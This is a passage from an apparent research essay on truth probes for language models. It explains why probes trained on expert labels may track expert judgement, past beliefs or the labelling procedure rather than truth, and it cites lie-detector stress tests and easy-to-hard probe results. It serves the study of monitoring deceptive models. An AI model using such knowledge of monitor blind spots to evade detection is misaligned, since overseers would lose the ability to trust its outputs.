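People can fix that gap by collecting questions that the assistant usually gets wrong and labelling the answers correctly. The same method works for popular misconceptions, political leaning and instructions to deceive. In each case, someone has to think of the property that the probe might track instead of truth, find statements on which the two differ, and know the right answers.

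### The judgement of a knowledgeable person

A probe might predict what a knowledgeable person would say rather than whether a statement is true. Labels written by such people, as they usually are, can't distinguish the two, because any mistakes in their judgement also appear in the labels.

Suppose that experts label 1,000 statements and make 20 mistakes. A probe that predicts expert judgement can match all 1,000 labels, while a perfect truth probe matches only 980. Adding harder statements, on which experts err more often, widens this gap. Adding environments doesn't help if the same kind of expert labels all of them, because the relation between the expert-judgement probe's output and the label is then perfectly invariant.

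A language model plausibly represents such judgements. Farquhar and colleagues argued that features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text on the internet. They expected many features to be as consistent as truth, disagreeing with Burns, who had suggested there would be so few that researchers could list them and identify the right one.

The number of candidates for what an invariant probe tracks may matter less than how one chooses between them. If each well-chosen question eliminates half of the remaining candidates, ten questions reduce 1,024 to one. This can separate truth from the beliefs of a medieval physician, but not from the judgement of the person answering the questions.

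Labels from other sources help to some extent. Claims that experts once accepted and later rejected can separate truth from past expert belief, but not from present expert belief. The personas in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for example, include a phlogiston chemist and a Victorian who attributes disease to bad air. A computer can label multiplications that nobody could do mentally, but a person with a computer would give the same answers. Whatever procedure produces the labels, a probe could be tracking the output of that procedure instead of truth.

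Labeling the data with several procedures that make different errors would be better than using one. A feature that reproduces one procedure's mistakes would fit the others' labels less well, so comparing its fit across label sources could expose it. The comparison would not reveal mistakes that all the procedures share.

Researchers can also simulate the problem by withholding labels they have. Mallen and colleagues did this with the quirky models, and probes trained on easy questions recovered much of the truth on hard ones. In another encouraging case, Canavan and colleagues' easy-to-hard probe, trained only on number comparisons, separated safe from malicious sequences of computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 in the 8B model. In both studies the researchers knew the hard answers, and the rivals to truth they built were simpler than a person's judgement.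 Canavan and colleagues warned that on questions nobody can check, a failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.
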